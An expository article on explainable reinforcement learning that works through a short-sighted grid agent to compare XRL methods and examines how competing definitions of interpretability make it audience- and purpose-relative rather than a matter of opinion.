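# Why the definition of interpretability is subjective, and what that does to comparisons of explainable reinforcement learning methods

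## Reinforcement learning agents and the explanations offered for them

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning understandable to people. These agents learn by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward for some of them, and adjusting to collect more reward, without being given correct answers to copy. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) reviewed 189 studies, nearly all from 2017 or later. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covered more than 250 papers and found no agreement on how to classify them. Researchers also define interpretability itself in different ways, and a method that does well under one definition can do badly under another, so it is hard to say which methods are better.

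### States, rewards and policies

An agent works in a loop. It observes a *state*, the description of the situation that its designers supply, such as the pixels of a game screen or the readings of a car's sensors. It then takes an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number that may be zero or negative. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

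The agent's *policy*, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A deterministic policy gives one action per state, while a stochastic policy gives a probability for each action. The goal of training is to find the policy that yields the most reward over the whole run, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be the right one if it leads to more reward later.

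The total that the agent maximises is the *return*. Later rewards usually count for less in it, because a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Bekkemoen gives four reasons for discounting: people and animals prefer early rewards, money is better invested now than later, distant rewards are less certain, and the mathematics is easier because an infinite sum of bounded rewards stays finite when γ is below 1. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes γ more simply as controlling the trade-off between immediate and future reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward fifty steps away keeps about 60% of its value, while at γ = 0.3, a reward only five steps away keeps about 0.24%.

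*Value* is expected return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent with accurate action values can choose the action with the highest one. These values fit in a table when the problem is small, but in a large problem a neural network has to approximate them, or approximate the policy directly, and a person who inspects the network sees only many numerical weights.

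### A short-sighted agent on a grid

A grid of 6 by 6 cells, with a small treasure worth +1 and a large treasure worth +10, can illustrate most of what follows. The agent moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches either treasure. The grid is a simplified version, without pits, of one that Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) proposed for a benchmark in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*.

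Let dS be the number of steps to the small treasure and dL the number of steps to the large one. A treasure that the agent reaches on step d arrives after d − 1 steps of delay, so the agent prefers the large treasure when

10γ^(dL−1) > γ^(dS−1).

Dividing both sides by γ^(dS−1) and taking logarithms gives

dL − dS < ln 10 / ln(1/γ).

For γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 229 steps. No two cells of the grid are more than 10 steps apart, so this agent always goes for the large treasure. For γ = 0.3, it is about 1.9 steps, so the agent gives up the large treasure whenever it is at least two steps farther away than the small one. Rachum and colleagues list this fault, a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, as "mild myopia".

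In this example, the small treasure is in the bottom left corner and the large one is in the bottom right. Columns are numbered 1 to 6 from the left, and rows 1 to 6 from the bottom. When several routes are equally short, the agent moves sideways first and then down. The short-sighted agent heads for the small treasure from columns 1 and 2 and for the large one from everywhere else. From column 2, row 3, the small treasure is 3 steps away and worth 0.3² = 0.09 to the agent, while the large one is 6 steps away and worth 10 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.024, so the agent turns left. With γ = 0.99, the values would be 0.98 and 9.51, and it would turn right.

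### Interpretable policies and post-hoc explanations

A developer who wants to understand such an agent has two broad options. The first is to use an *interpretable policy*, which has a readable form from the start, such as a small decision tree, a set of rules or a short program. Saulières counts 54 works that learn one directly. The second is to train whatever works best, normally a neural network, and then use a separate method to produce a *post-hoc explanation* of it.

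The distinction between interpretable policies and post-hoc explanations is less clear when the explanation method produces a new policy. A *surrogate policy* is a simpler policy trained to imitate a complex one. It is an interpretable policy if the developer runs it in place of the original network, and a post-hoc explanation if the network continues to make the decisions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) warns that an explanation of the second kind "is still the approximated model, not the original policy". The survey also distinguishes *local* explanations, which concern one decision, from *global* ones, which concern the policy as a whole.

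Six kinds of method recur in the literature. Each is used to answer a different question and produces a different type of output. The examples below show what each might produce for the short-sighted agent. They were worked out by hand from the values above, not taken from an experiment.

### Explaining a single choice

A *saliency map* shows which parts of the picture the agent's choice depends on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues blur a small region of the game screen, feed the blurred screen to the network and measure how much the network's scores for the actions change (half the squared distance between the scores before and after). They repeat this across the screen and display the results as a coloured overlay. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching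 it play, they had thought that it first lured the opponent to one side. But the overlay was bright on the agent's own paddle and dark almost everywhere else, including on the ball. They interpreted this to mean that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that works because Pong is fully predictable. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) lists this interpretation among 46 claims about agents' behaviour, from 11 papers, that researchers had based on saliency maps.

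The treasures on the grid never move, so a network can compute the agent's next step from its position alone. A saliency map for column 2, row 3 might show one bright patch over the agent's cell, with both treasures dark. The map for a far-sighted agent could look the same.

*Reward decomposition* compares two actions by showing how much more or less of each type of reward the agent can expect from one than from the other. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split the reward into named types before training and have the agent learn a separate action value for each type. These values add up to the ordinary action value. Subtracting one action's values from another's gives a set of advantages and disadvantages, which are shown as a bar chart. When there are many bars, the method can pick out the smallest set of advantages that outweighs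 the combined disadvantages.

The parts have to describe the policy the agent follows. An older training scheme failed at this because it learned each part as if the agent were maximizing that reward alone. In a test grid with gold and treasure, an agent trained that way stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. The bars showed that it did this because the part for gold predicted that gold was still to come after any move that did not end the episode, although the agent was never going to fetch it.

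For the short-sighted agent in column 2, row 3, the chart comparing left with right would have a bar of +0.09 for the small treasure and one of about −0.024 for the large treasure. A developer who knows about discounting may guess from the shorter bar why a prize of 10 counts for only a fortieth of a point.

A user may instead ask why the agent did *not* do something else. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) answer with a *counterfactual state*, a picture of the situation changed as little as possible so that the agent takes the other action. In their Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but in the counterfactual picture, where one enemy is missing, it moves right. They train one network to compress a game screen into a code that leaves out information about the agent's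 choice, and a second network to rebuild the screen from that code and a set of action probabilities. Shifting the probabilities towards the other action then produces an altered screen. They acknowledge that the method does not account for the long-term consequences of actions. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which presents a successor, describes the method as the only known earlier work on visual counterfactuals for reinforcement learning agents.

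If a user asks why the short-sighted agent does not go right, the method might return the same grid with the agent one column over, in column 3. This answer is correct and shows where the agent's behaviour changes, but the user still has to work out why it changes at all.

### Summarising behaviour in clips

Watching an agent play is the obvious way to get to know it, but most of what it does is dull. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, set out to show how an agent behaves where its choice matters most. Their algorithm runs the agent in simulation and scores each state by its importance,

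I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a),

that is, by how much the agent stands to lose from the worst action available. It keeps the states with the highest scores and cuts a clip around each. In their experiments with the game Ms. Pac-Man a summary was five clips of 40 states each. A variant compares each new candidate with the most similar clip already in the summary, so that five near-identical scenes do not crowd out the rest.

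On the grid, this method can miss the short-sighted agent's mistake. In the cell directly above the large treasure, the agent's best action is worth 10 and its worst 0.9, so the importance is 9.1. In column 2, row 3, where it makes the mistake, the importance is about 0.08. With plenty of simulated runs to choose from, a summary ranked by importance alone would consist of five clips of the agent walking up to the large treasure and taking it, and a viewer would see nothing wrong. The variant might do better, since a run that ends in the opposite corner looks different enough to be included.

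### Rewriting the policy as a tree or a program

The two remaining methods give the user a second policy to read. In a decision tree, as *MAVIPER* (2022) describes it, each internal node compares one feature of the state with a cutoff value and each leaf gives an action. The tree is meant to show which sequence of tests leads from a state to the agent's action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that extracts such a tree from a trained network. In each round, VIPER plays the game with the latest tree (in the first round, with the network itself), records the action the network would have taken in every state that came up, and adds these state-action pairs to a data set. It then draws a sample in which states where a wrong action would lose more reward appear more often, and fits a new tree to that sample.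 After the last round, it keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER mainly to produce policies that a computer could verify, rather than ones that people could easily read. For instance, they wanted to prove that an agent never loses a toy version of Pong. They called their trees, which had under 1,000 nodes, relatively small. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a person cannot carry out the computations of a deep VIPER tree.

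A decision tree needs only three tests to describe the short-sighted agent's whole policy. The first test is whether the column is 2 or lower, which puts the odd border between columns 2 and 3 at the top of the tree. If it is, the agent goes down in column 1 and left in column 2. Otherwise, it goes down in column 6 and right in the others. But VIPER weights each state by its value minus its lowest action value, which equals importance in HIGHLIGHTS if the agent always takes its best action. The cells near the large treasure therefore dominate the sample. If a user limited the tree to one test, VIPER would most likely test for column 6 and send the agent right from everywhere else, so the tree would describe a far-sighted agent.

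A *programmatic policy* explains an agent through a short program that behaves like it. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) first choose a small programming language and a *sketch*, a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. They train a neural network, then repeatedly search programs similar to the current one for the program whose outputs are closest to the network's. As they search, they add situations the program encounters to the comparison, because it may get into trouble, such as steering into a wall, that never arises when the network drives. For a simulated racing car with 29 sensors, the search found an acceleration rule that uses two of them. When the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track, the rule adjusts the engine speed towards a target of 0.44, and otherwise towards 0.40.

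For the grid, a sketch that permits distances might produce a one-line program that heads for the large treasure if dL − dS is less than 2 and for the small one otherwise. The 2 is the limit of 1.9 rounded up to whole steps, and none of the other five objects comes as close to revealing the fault. A sketch that permits only column numbers would produce the tree's rule again, and the user would learn only about this grid. The researcher chooses the sketch, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the language and the sketch "characterize what we consider 'interpretable'".

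## Definitions of interpretability in use

Verma and colleagues decided what would count as interpretable by choosing a programming language. Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning more often start from a definition written for machine learning in general, where the typical model makes a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) left reinforcement learning out of his analysis to keep it clear. The definitions still apply to reinforcement learning if a policy counts as a model that takes a state as input and outputs an action.

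### What a person has to understand

Lipton observed that papers often called their models interpretable without defining the word. He concluded that the word "has no formal technical meaning" and covers several distinct ideas, which he sorted into *transparency* ("how does the model work?") and *post-hoc explanation* ("what else can the model tell me?"). A model can be transparent because a person can work through all of it, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because its training algorithm has known properties, such as always arriving at the same solution. A post-hoc explanation can be useful without revealing any of this. For example, people explain their decisions in words although nobody can read the workings of their brains, so they are interpretable in the post-hoc sense but not transparent.

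In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) reserves "interpretable" for models that people can read directly. Such a model is usually "constrained in model form", either to be useful to someone or to respect something known about the domain (for example, that the output should only rise when a certain input rises). She argues that no all-purpose definition is possible because the right constraint differs between domains. Her opposite term, *black box*, covers functions that are too complicated for anyone to comprehend and functions that are proprietary, even if they are as simple as a three-line rule.

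*Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) treats interpretation as something an analyst does. It defines interpretable machine learning as "the extraction of relevant knowledge from a machine-learning model", where knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into its problem. The knowledge may concern relationships in the data or relationships that the model has learned. An earlier version of the paper, *Interpretable machine learning*, mentioned only "domain relationships contained in data". The difference matters when an agent is faulty. A developer studying the short-sighted agent might discover that there is a treasure on the right, which is a fact about the grid, or that the agent undervalues late rewards, which is a fact about the agent. The earlier wording clearly covers only the first discovery.

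The other definitions depend on a person's understanding. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, call a method interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict" its result (quoted in Puiutta and Veith, 2020, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Been Kim also co-wrote *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which defines interpretability much more loosely as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". That paper adds that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive".

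*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other. Miller defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", a definition he takes from an earlier survey by Biran and Cotton. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* credits this definition to Miller and also gives one about predicting the model's result, apparently as an alternative.

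Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, start from a dictionary entry for "explanation" and note that only the listener can judge whether something has become clear. They therefore define explainability relative to "a certain audience", as "the details and reasons a model gives" to be understood.

The table compares these definitions on four points. Where the authors state no test, it gives the one their wording implies.

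| Definition | What is interpretable | What a person understands | What would show it | Who has to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton, transparency | The model, its parts or its training algorithm | How the model works | A person can work through the model or say what each part means | "a person" |
| Lipton, post-hoc explanation | The model together with an explanation | Anything useful about the model | No test stated or implied | Practitioners and end users |
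| Rudin | The model | What the model computes | The form of the model and its usefulness in the domain | "someone" |
| Murdoch and colleagues | The knowledge an analyst extracts | Relationships in the data or in the model | Accuracy of the model, accuracy of the description, relevance | A particular audience |
| Kim and colleagues | The method | What result the method will give | Users predict results correctly and quickly | "a user" |
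| Doshi-Velez and Kim | The system's ability to explain | Left open | An experiment, with or without people | "a human" |
| Miller | The model | The cause of a decision | An observer can name the cause (implied) | "an observer" |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | The model, through the reasons it gives | How the model functions | The audience finds the reasons clear (implied) | A certain audience |

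The definitions differ most in the third column. Someone who has memorised the three-test tree from the previous section can predict every move of the short-sighted agent without knowing why it turns left in column 2. That person understands the agent by Kim and colleagues' definition but not by Miller's. Nearly all the definitions mention a person, as the last column shows, but only those of Murdoch and colleagues and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are incomplete until that person is specified. This dependence on the person does not by itself settle whether interpretability is subjective.

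### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Researchers also disagree about whether "interpretable" and "explainable" mean the same thing. Miller equates them, while Murdoch and colleagues count explainable machine learning as part of interpretable machine learning. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues complain that others mix the two up. They call interpretability a passive characteristic of a model (how much sense it makes to an observer) and explainability an active one (what the model does to clarify itself), and treat explainability as the broader concept. But a few lines later their glossary defines interpretability as an ability to explain, which doesn't fit their description of it as passive. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of models that are readable by design, says this vocabulary makes the literature "very difficult to follow", even for its authors.

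Rudin argues that an explanation can misrepresent the model it is meant to explain. In the usual sense, she writes, an explanation is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what a black box does. If it reproduced everything, nobody would need the black box, so it must be wrong somewhere. It may also produce the same outputs as the black box in a different way. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so race could help to predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

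Her argument works against surrogate policies, which are second models of this kind. It is weaker against explanations that don't try to replace the policy. For example, the reward-decomposition chart for the short-sighted agent is incomplete but not wrong, because it gives the correct values for one cell and leaves out the others.

In their survey of reinforcement learning, Puiutta and Veith found no agreed term and suggested two possible reasons. Researchers may use different words for the same thing because the words have no fixed meaning, or they may distinguish between the words without saying so. Puiutta and Veith proposed using only "interpretability", meaning the ability both to extract explanations of a model's decisions and to present them so that people, including non-experts, can predict its behaviour. This combines the definitions of Doshi-Velez and Kim and of Kim and colleagues,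 and specifies an audience that neither had mentioned.

Puiutta and Veith also sort methods into post-hoc ones and *intrinsic* ones, which restrict the model's complexity during training. Their table of methods shows how hard this distinction is to apply. It lists Verma and colleagues' programs as intrinsic, although their method starts with a trained network and searches for a program that imitates it. It also lists reward decomposition as post-hoc, although the designer has to split the reward before training begins.

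*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction between interpretability, "an intrinsic property of a model", and explainability, "a post-hoc operation". It then divides interpretability into three facets: the inputs, the model of the environment (its transitions and rewards) and the decision-making. On the grid, an agent that receives its column number has a more readable input than one that receives pixels, even if both follow the same policy.

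Other researchers have not adopted this usage. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "interpretable RL" for a method that picks out revealing runs of an already trained policy, which Glanois and colleagues would call explainability. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats transparent algorithms as a kind of explainability. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) describes the positions of Lipton, Miller, and Murdoch and colleagues without choosing among them. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), which proposed the first workshop on the subject, lists the difference between explainability and interpretability as its first open question. The literature on "interpretable reinforcement learning" therefore includes both methods that produce small trees and methods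 that produce video clips, with no common definition by which to rank them.

### A deep tree, a tiny network and a false story

Three cases show where the definitions disagree. The first is a decision tree that plays a large game and runs 20 tests before each action. If every branch is that long, the tree has 2²⁰ leaves, or just over a million.

The second is a neural network small enough to print here. Its only input is the agent's column number c, from which it computes two hidden values:

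h₁ = max(0, c − 3.5) and h₂ = max(0, 3.5 − c).

It then gives each action a score and takes the action with the highest one:

- down: h₁ + h₂
- left: 2
- right: 2.4 − 0.5h₂
- up: 0

In column 2, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1.5, so down scores 1.5, left 2 and right 1.65, and the agent goes left. In column 3, right scores highest, at 2.15, so the agent goes right. The network's choices also match the short-sighted agent's in the other columns, so it reproduces that agent's whole policy.

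The third case is a false explanation that a language model or a person might give of the same agent's behavior: "The long walk to the large treasure is dangerous. From the two columns nearest the small treasure the agent plays safe and takes that one, and from the others it accepts the risk." The grid contains no danger, and the agent turns left because its discount factor is 0.3.

Lipton had something like the first two cases in mind when he wrote that deep decision trees could be less transparent than compact neural networks. The other judgments below come from applying each definition as worded.

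| Definition | Deep tree | Tiny network | False story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton, transparency | No, as a whole | Yes | No |
| Lipton, post-hoc explanation | Only with an added explanation | Only with an added explanation | Yes, if it is useful |
| Rudin | No, too complicated | Yes, unless it is secret | No |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Not without further analysis | Yes, for a numerate audience | No |
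| Kim and colleagues | Yes, if 20 tests are quick enough | Yes | Yes |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Needs an experiment | Needs an experiment | The wording allows it |
| Miller | Yes, for one decision at a time | Yes | No |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Depends on the audience | Depends on the audience | The wording allows it |

Under all of these definitions, whether a policy is interpretable depends on more than whether it is a tree or a neural network. But researchers talk as if the format were enough to decide. Puiutta and Veith write that decision trees "have a simple structure and can be easily understood", but a tree with a million leaves would fail their requirement if non-experts could not use it to predict the model's behaviour.

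The network does not fully qualify as interpretable either. A person can easily calculate its output, and the hidden values measure how far the agent is to the right or left of the middle of the grid. But the 0.5 in the score for "right" has no particular meaning, and any number between about 0.27 and 0.8 would produce the same behaviour. The network therefore does not meet one of Lipton's forms of transparency, which requires every part of the model to make sense.

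The false story is the most troubling case because it passes Kim and colleagues' test. A reader who believes it can correctly predict from every cell which treasure the agent will go for. Trying the agent on a new grid would not necessarily expose the problem, because predictions from a true but narrow account can fail there too. On a grid ten columns wide, with the treasures still in the bottom corners, the agent would go for the small treasure from the first four columns. The false story would be wrong about columns 3 and 4, but so would the three-test tree, which describes the agent accurately on the original grid.

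Murdoch and colleagues explicitly exclude the false story by requiring *descriptive accuracy*, the degree to which an interpretation "objectively captures the relationships learned by machine-learning models". Miller's definition excludes it because a person cannot understand a cause that does not exist. He uses a separate word, *justification*, for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it. Yet he allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win a person's trust or get them to act in a positive way. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are inconsistent. Their main definition does not mention truth, but their glossary ties explainability to an "accurate proxy of the decision maker", which would exclude the story.

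### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim were less interested in perfecting a definition of interpretability than in replacing what they called a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They wrote that researchers either showed that a system was useful in some application and inferred that it must be interpretable, or declared a class of models interpretable and then looked for the best model in that class. Neither approach lets researchers compare different kinds of models or explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples, and it is similarly difficult to compare a decision tree with few tests and a summary with few clips.

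They proposed three levels of evaluation instead. In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do a real task, or part of one, with the explanation. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, the researcher measures how well they diagnose patients with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the explanation should be compared with ones written by people for the same task. For the short-sighted agent, a researcher could give developers the explanation and count how many notice that the discount factor is wrong.

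*Human-grounded* evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that volunteers without special training can take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three experiments:

- Participants see two explanations and choose the better one.
- Participants see an explanation and an input, and have to say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct.
- Participants see an explanation, an input and an output, and have to say what would need to change for the model to give a different output.

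The second experiment uses the 2016 definition as a test, so what had been the meaning of interpretability became one of several ways to measure it. The false story would do well in this experiment and could easily win the first one too, because people tend to like a story with a motive. It would do badly with the developers, because it would send them looking for a danger that does not exist.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of tests in a tree, and shows that a new method improves it. This is inexpensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim accept it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Otherwise they consider it most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks what people understand. Kohler and colleagues were still asking in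 2024 how to "rigorously define and measure interpretability in policies, without user studies".

The three levels can rank the same explanations differently. The three-test tree and the one-line program that compares distances both accurately describe the short-sighted agent. The program is shorter, so it scores better if the researcher counts tests. Volunteers who have to predict the next move would probably do better with the tree, because they can look up a column number instead of counting steps to both corners. Developers who have to find the fault would learn more from the program, because it shows that the agent gives up a prize ten times as large to save two steps.

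Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table that would help determine which stand-ins can be trusted for which purposes. It would have a row for every real task and a column for every method, and each cell would record how well people did at that task with that method. Statistical analysis of the table could then show which tasks need similar explanations, and so which methods to try on a new task. They expected the table to be expensive to fill in, because each cell requires its own evaluation in a real application.

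## What "subjective" means when said of interpretability

Researchers who call interpretability subjective can mean at least five different things:

- *Opinion*: a policy is interpretable if someone finds it so, and nobody can be wrong about this.
- *Audience*: the same policy is interpretable to some people and not to others.
- *Purpose*: the same policy is interpretable enough for one use and not for another.
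- *Value judgement*: someone has to choose which audience and which purpose matter most, and no measurement can make that choice.
- *Unsettled word*: researchers apply "interpretable" to different things.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Digestibility depends on the eater, since cows can digest grass and people cannot. But it is not a matter of opinion, and biologists agree on what the word means. The word "bank" has two meanings, yet whether a building is a bank does not depend on who is looking at it.

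The rival definitions in the previous section show that researchers have not settled on a meaning for "interpretable". They could fix that by agreeing on one, but the short-sighted agent's tree would still be clear to some readers and not to others, so the other four claims need a separate argument.

### From understanding to subjectivity

One such argument has four steps:

1. A policy is interpretable if a person can understand it.
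2. Whether a person can understand it depends on that person's concepts and skills.
3. So no policy is interpretable without qualification. It is only interpretable *to* someone.
4. So interpretability is subjective.

Most of the definitions in the previous section support step 1, but some philosophers would reword it. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) defines interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to make it more understandable, and interpretability as the ability to provide an interpretation. An explanation can then be interpretable before anybody understands it, much as a book can be translatable before anybody has translated it. Interpretability still depends on people under this definition, because an explanation can only become more understandable to somebody.

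Step 2 has wide support among philosophers of science. Erasmus and colleagues compare several accounts of understanding and find that they all require a person to have an explanation and to meet a further condition that does not depend on the explanation alone. For Henk de Regt, whom they quote, the further condition is that the explanation rests on an intelligible theory. Scientists find a theory T intelligible if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". Someone who met this standard for the short-sighted agent would see, without calculating 10 × 0.3⁵, that it settles for small prizes nearby. Two people looking at the same formulas can differ in this ability.

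Erasmus and colleagues add that a person can understand one thing but not another with exactly the same structure, such as a sentence and its translation into a language the person cannot read. The three-test tree and the tiny network from the previous section are nearly such a pair, since they choose the same action in all six columns. A reader who finds the tree obvious may not understand the network's formulas. A complete record of what a policy does in every state is therefore not enough to determine how understandable the policy is.

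Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that using the best-informed experts as the standard audience for judging interpretability does not work for machine learning. The sciences roughly follow this standard, since novices are expected to become experts and master the best explanations available. But nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer who uses a model to acquire the expertise of a computer scientist, so a model that only computer scientists can follow remains opaque to the people who act on its output.

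Step 3 then follows, and several authors state it outright. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) proposes asking to whom a system is interpretable instead of whether it is interpretable. *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) says that intelligibility "is not a property of models (or model-classes) in isolation". People can still leave out "to whom" when it makes no difference. For example, a policy that always moves right is interpretable to practically anyone.

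The argument now depends on what "subjective" means in step 4. If it means "dependent on a person", step 4 only repeats step 3 more dramatically. If it means "a matter of opinion", step 4 does not follow.

### Why a relative property can be a matter of fact

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, compare explainability with size. A person of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player. "Tall" has no definite meaning until the speaker has a comparison group in mind, but then measuring the person is enough to determine whether the word applies.

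It helps to write the missing terms out. Let U(π, a, p) stand for how well an audience a can achieve a purpose p with the policy π and whatever explanation comes with it. The statement "π is interpretable" fills only one of the three places, so it is incomplete, and asking whether it is true is premature. The previous section's comparison of the three-test tree with the one-line program amounts to two complete statements:

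U(tree, volunteers, predicting moves) > U(program, volunteers, predicting moves)

U(tree, developers, finding the fault) < U(program, developers, finding the fault)

One researcher may report that the tree is more interpretable and another that the program is, and both may be right. Their reports look contradictory when they leave out the last two terms.

Nyrup and Robinson propose a definition of this form that also includes the person or program giving the explanation. A system is explainable to an audience to the extent that the explainer can give that audience information that lets it draw the inferences it needs for the purpose at hand. They base this on the view that understanding is an ability to draw inferences. On this view, someone who has memorised a textbook on computers but cannot infer from it that a broken disk may be why the machine stopped does not understand computers.

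In their account, the purpose at hand is that of the people making the claim, and the audience need not share it. In their example, Mo says he understands his fridge, meaning that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there. His purpose is now repair, so whether Jill understands the fridge in this sense depends on whether she can repair it, even if she doesn't want to. Similarly, a regulator can ask whether passengers could use an explanation to challenge a self-driving car's decision, even if no passenger has thought of doing so.

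Erasmus and colleagues write that understanding is at least partly "subjective or contextual" because it depends on the psychology of the person trying to understand. This is a looser sense of "subjective" than "a matter of opinion". For example, whether John can read French depends entirely on what is in his head, but an examiner can test it, and John may be wrong about how good his French is.

The comparison with height is imperfect, because understanding has no unit and a researcher can test only some of the inferences that a purpose calls for. Two good tests of the same audience may give somewhat different results, which makes U hard to measure but does not make it a matter of opinion.

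### A chess master, two engineers and a confident user

Suppose a chess-playing policy consists of a page of rules such as "blockade the isolated pawn, exchange the minor pieces and win the pawn in the endgame". A master who reads the page can say how the policy would handle a position the rules do not mention, while a novice can say almost nothing. They do not disagree, because both can accept that the policy is clear to the master and opaque to the novice. The example therefore supports the claim that interpretability depends on the audience, but not the claim that it is a matter of opinion.

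The reasons for the novice's difficulty are also matters of fact. Nyrup and Robinson list several obstacles that can keep an audience from drawing the inferences it needs, and the novice faces at least two. A glossary could supply the vocabulary the novice lacks, but the novice would still lack the *domain knowledge* to see why anyone would want to exchange pieces. The master would also struggle if the rules referred to quantities that correspond to nothing in chess as people know it. Nyrup and Robinson call this a failure of *semantic mapping*.

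They illustrate both problems with a system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, using one simple rule: activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, the rule is still simple, but nobody can connect it with anything they know about traffic. If the pixels show the turn-off to a main road leading to the junction, the rule makes sense, and an engineer can predict that it will fail when roadworks divert that road's traffic. If they show a car park in another part of the city, everyone can see what the rule refers to, but nobody knows why it works. The rule is equally short in all three cases, so its length is a poor guide to what people can do with it.

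When two people who seem to be the same audience disagree about whether something is interpretable, the reason may be that they need it for different purposes, rather than a mere difference of opinion. Ines and Tom are equally skilled engineers who have both read the three-test tree. Tom calls it interpretable and Ines does not. This may be because Tom has to predict the agent's moves, and the tree is enough for that. Ines has to repair the agent, so she needs to know why the border lies between columns 2 and 3, which the tree doesn't explain.

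Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, follows Hannon in distinguishing *explanatory* understanding (roughly, grasping a correct explanation), *objectual* understanding (grasping enough of the relations that tie a domain together) and *pragmatic* understanding (being able to do something). Tom has pragmatic understanding of the agent, at least for the task of predicting it. Ines wants explanatory understanding, with which she would know that the discount factor is 0.3. With objectual understanding, she could also say how the border would move if she changed the discount factor. At 0.5, the agent would accept a detour of up to ln 10 / ln 2, or about 3.3 steps, for the large treasure. The detour from column 2 is 3 steps, so the border would move one column to the left. At 0.7, the limit is about 6.5 steps, and the border would disappear because no detour on this grid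 is longer than 5.

Ines and Tom might also share a purpose but apply different standards. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper on research into the inner workings of neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) quote Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that someone also has to choose the metric that defines precision.

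The one-test tree from earlier, which sends the agent down in column 6 and right everywhere else, shows how much the metric matters. It matches the short-sighted agent in 23 of the 34 cells without a treasure, or 68%. If each cell is weighted by its importance, the gap between the agent's best and worst action values, the match rises to about 92%, because the tree's mistakes are all in columns where this gap is small. Tom could therefore call the tree precise while Ines calls it crude, each citing one of these figures.

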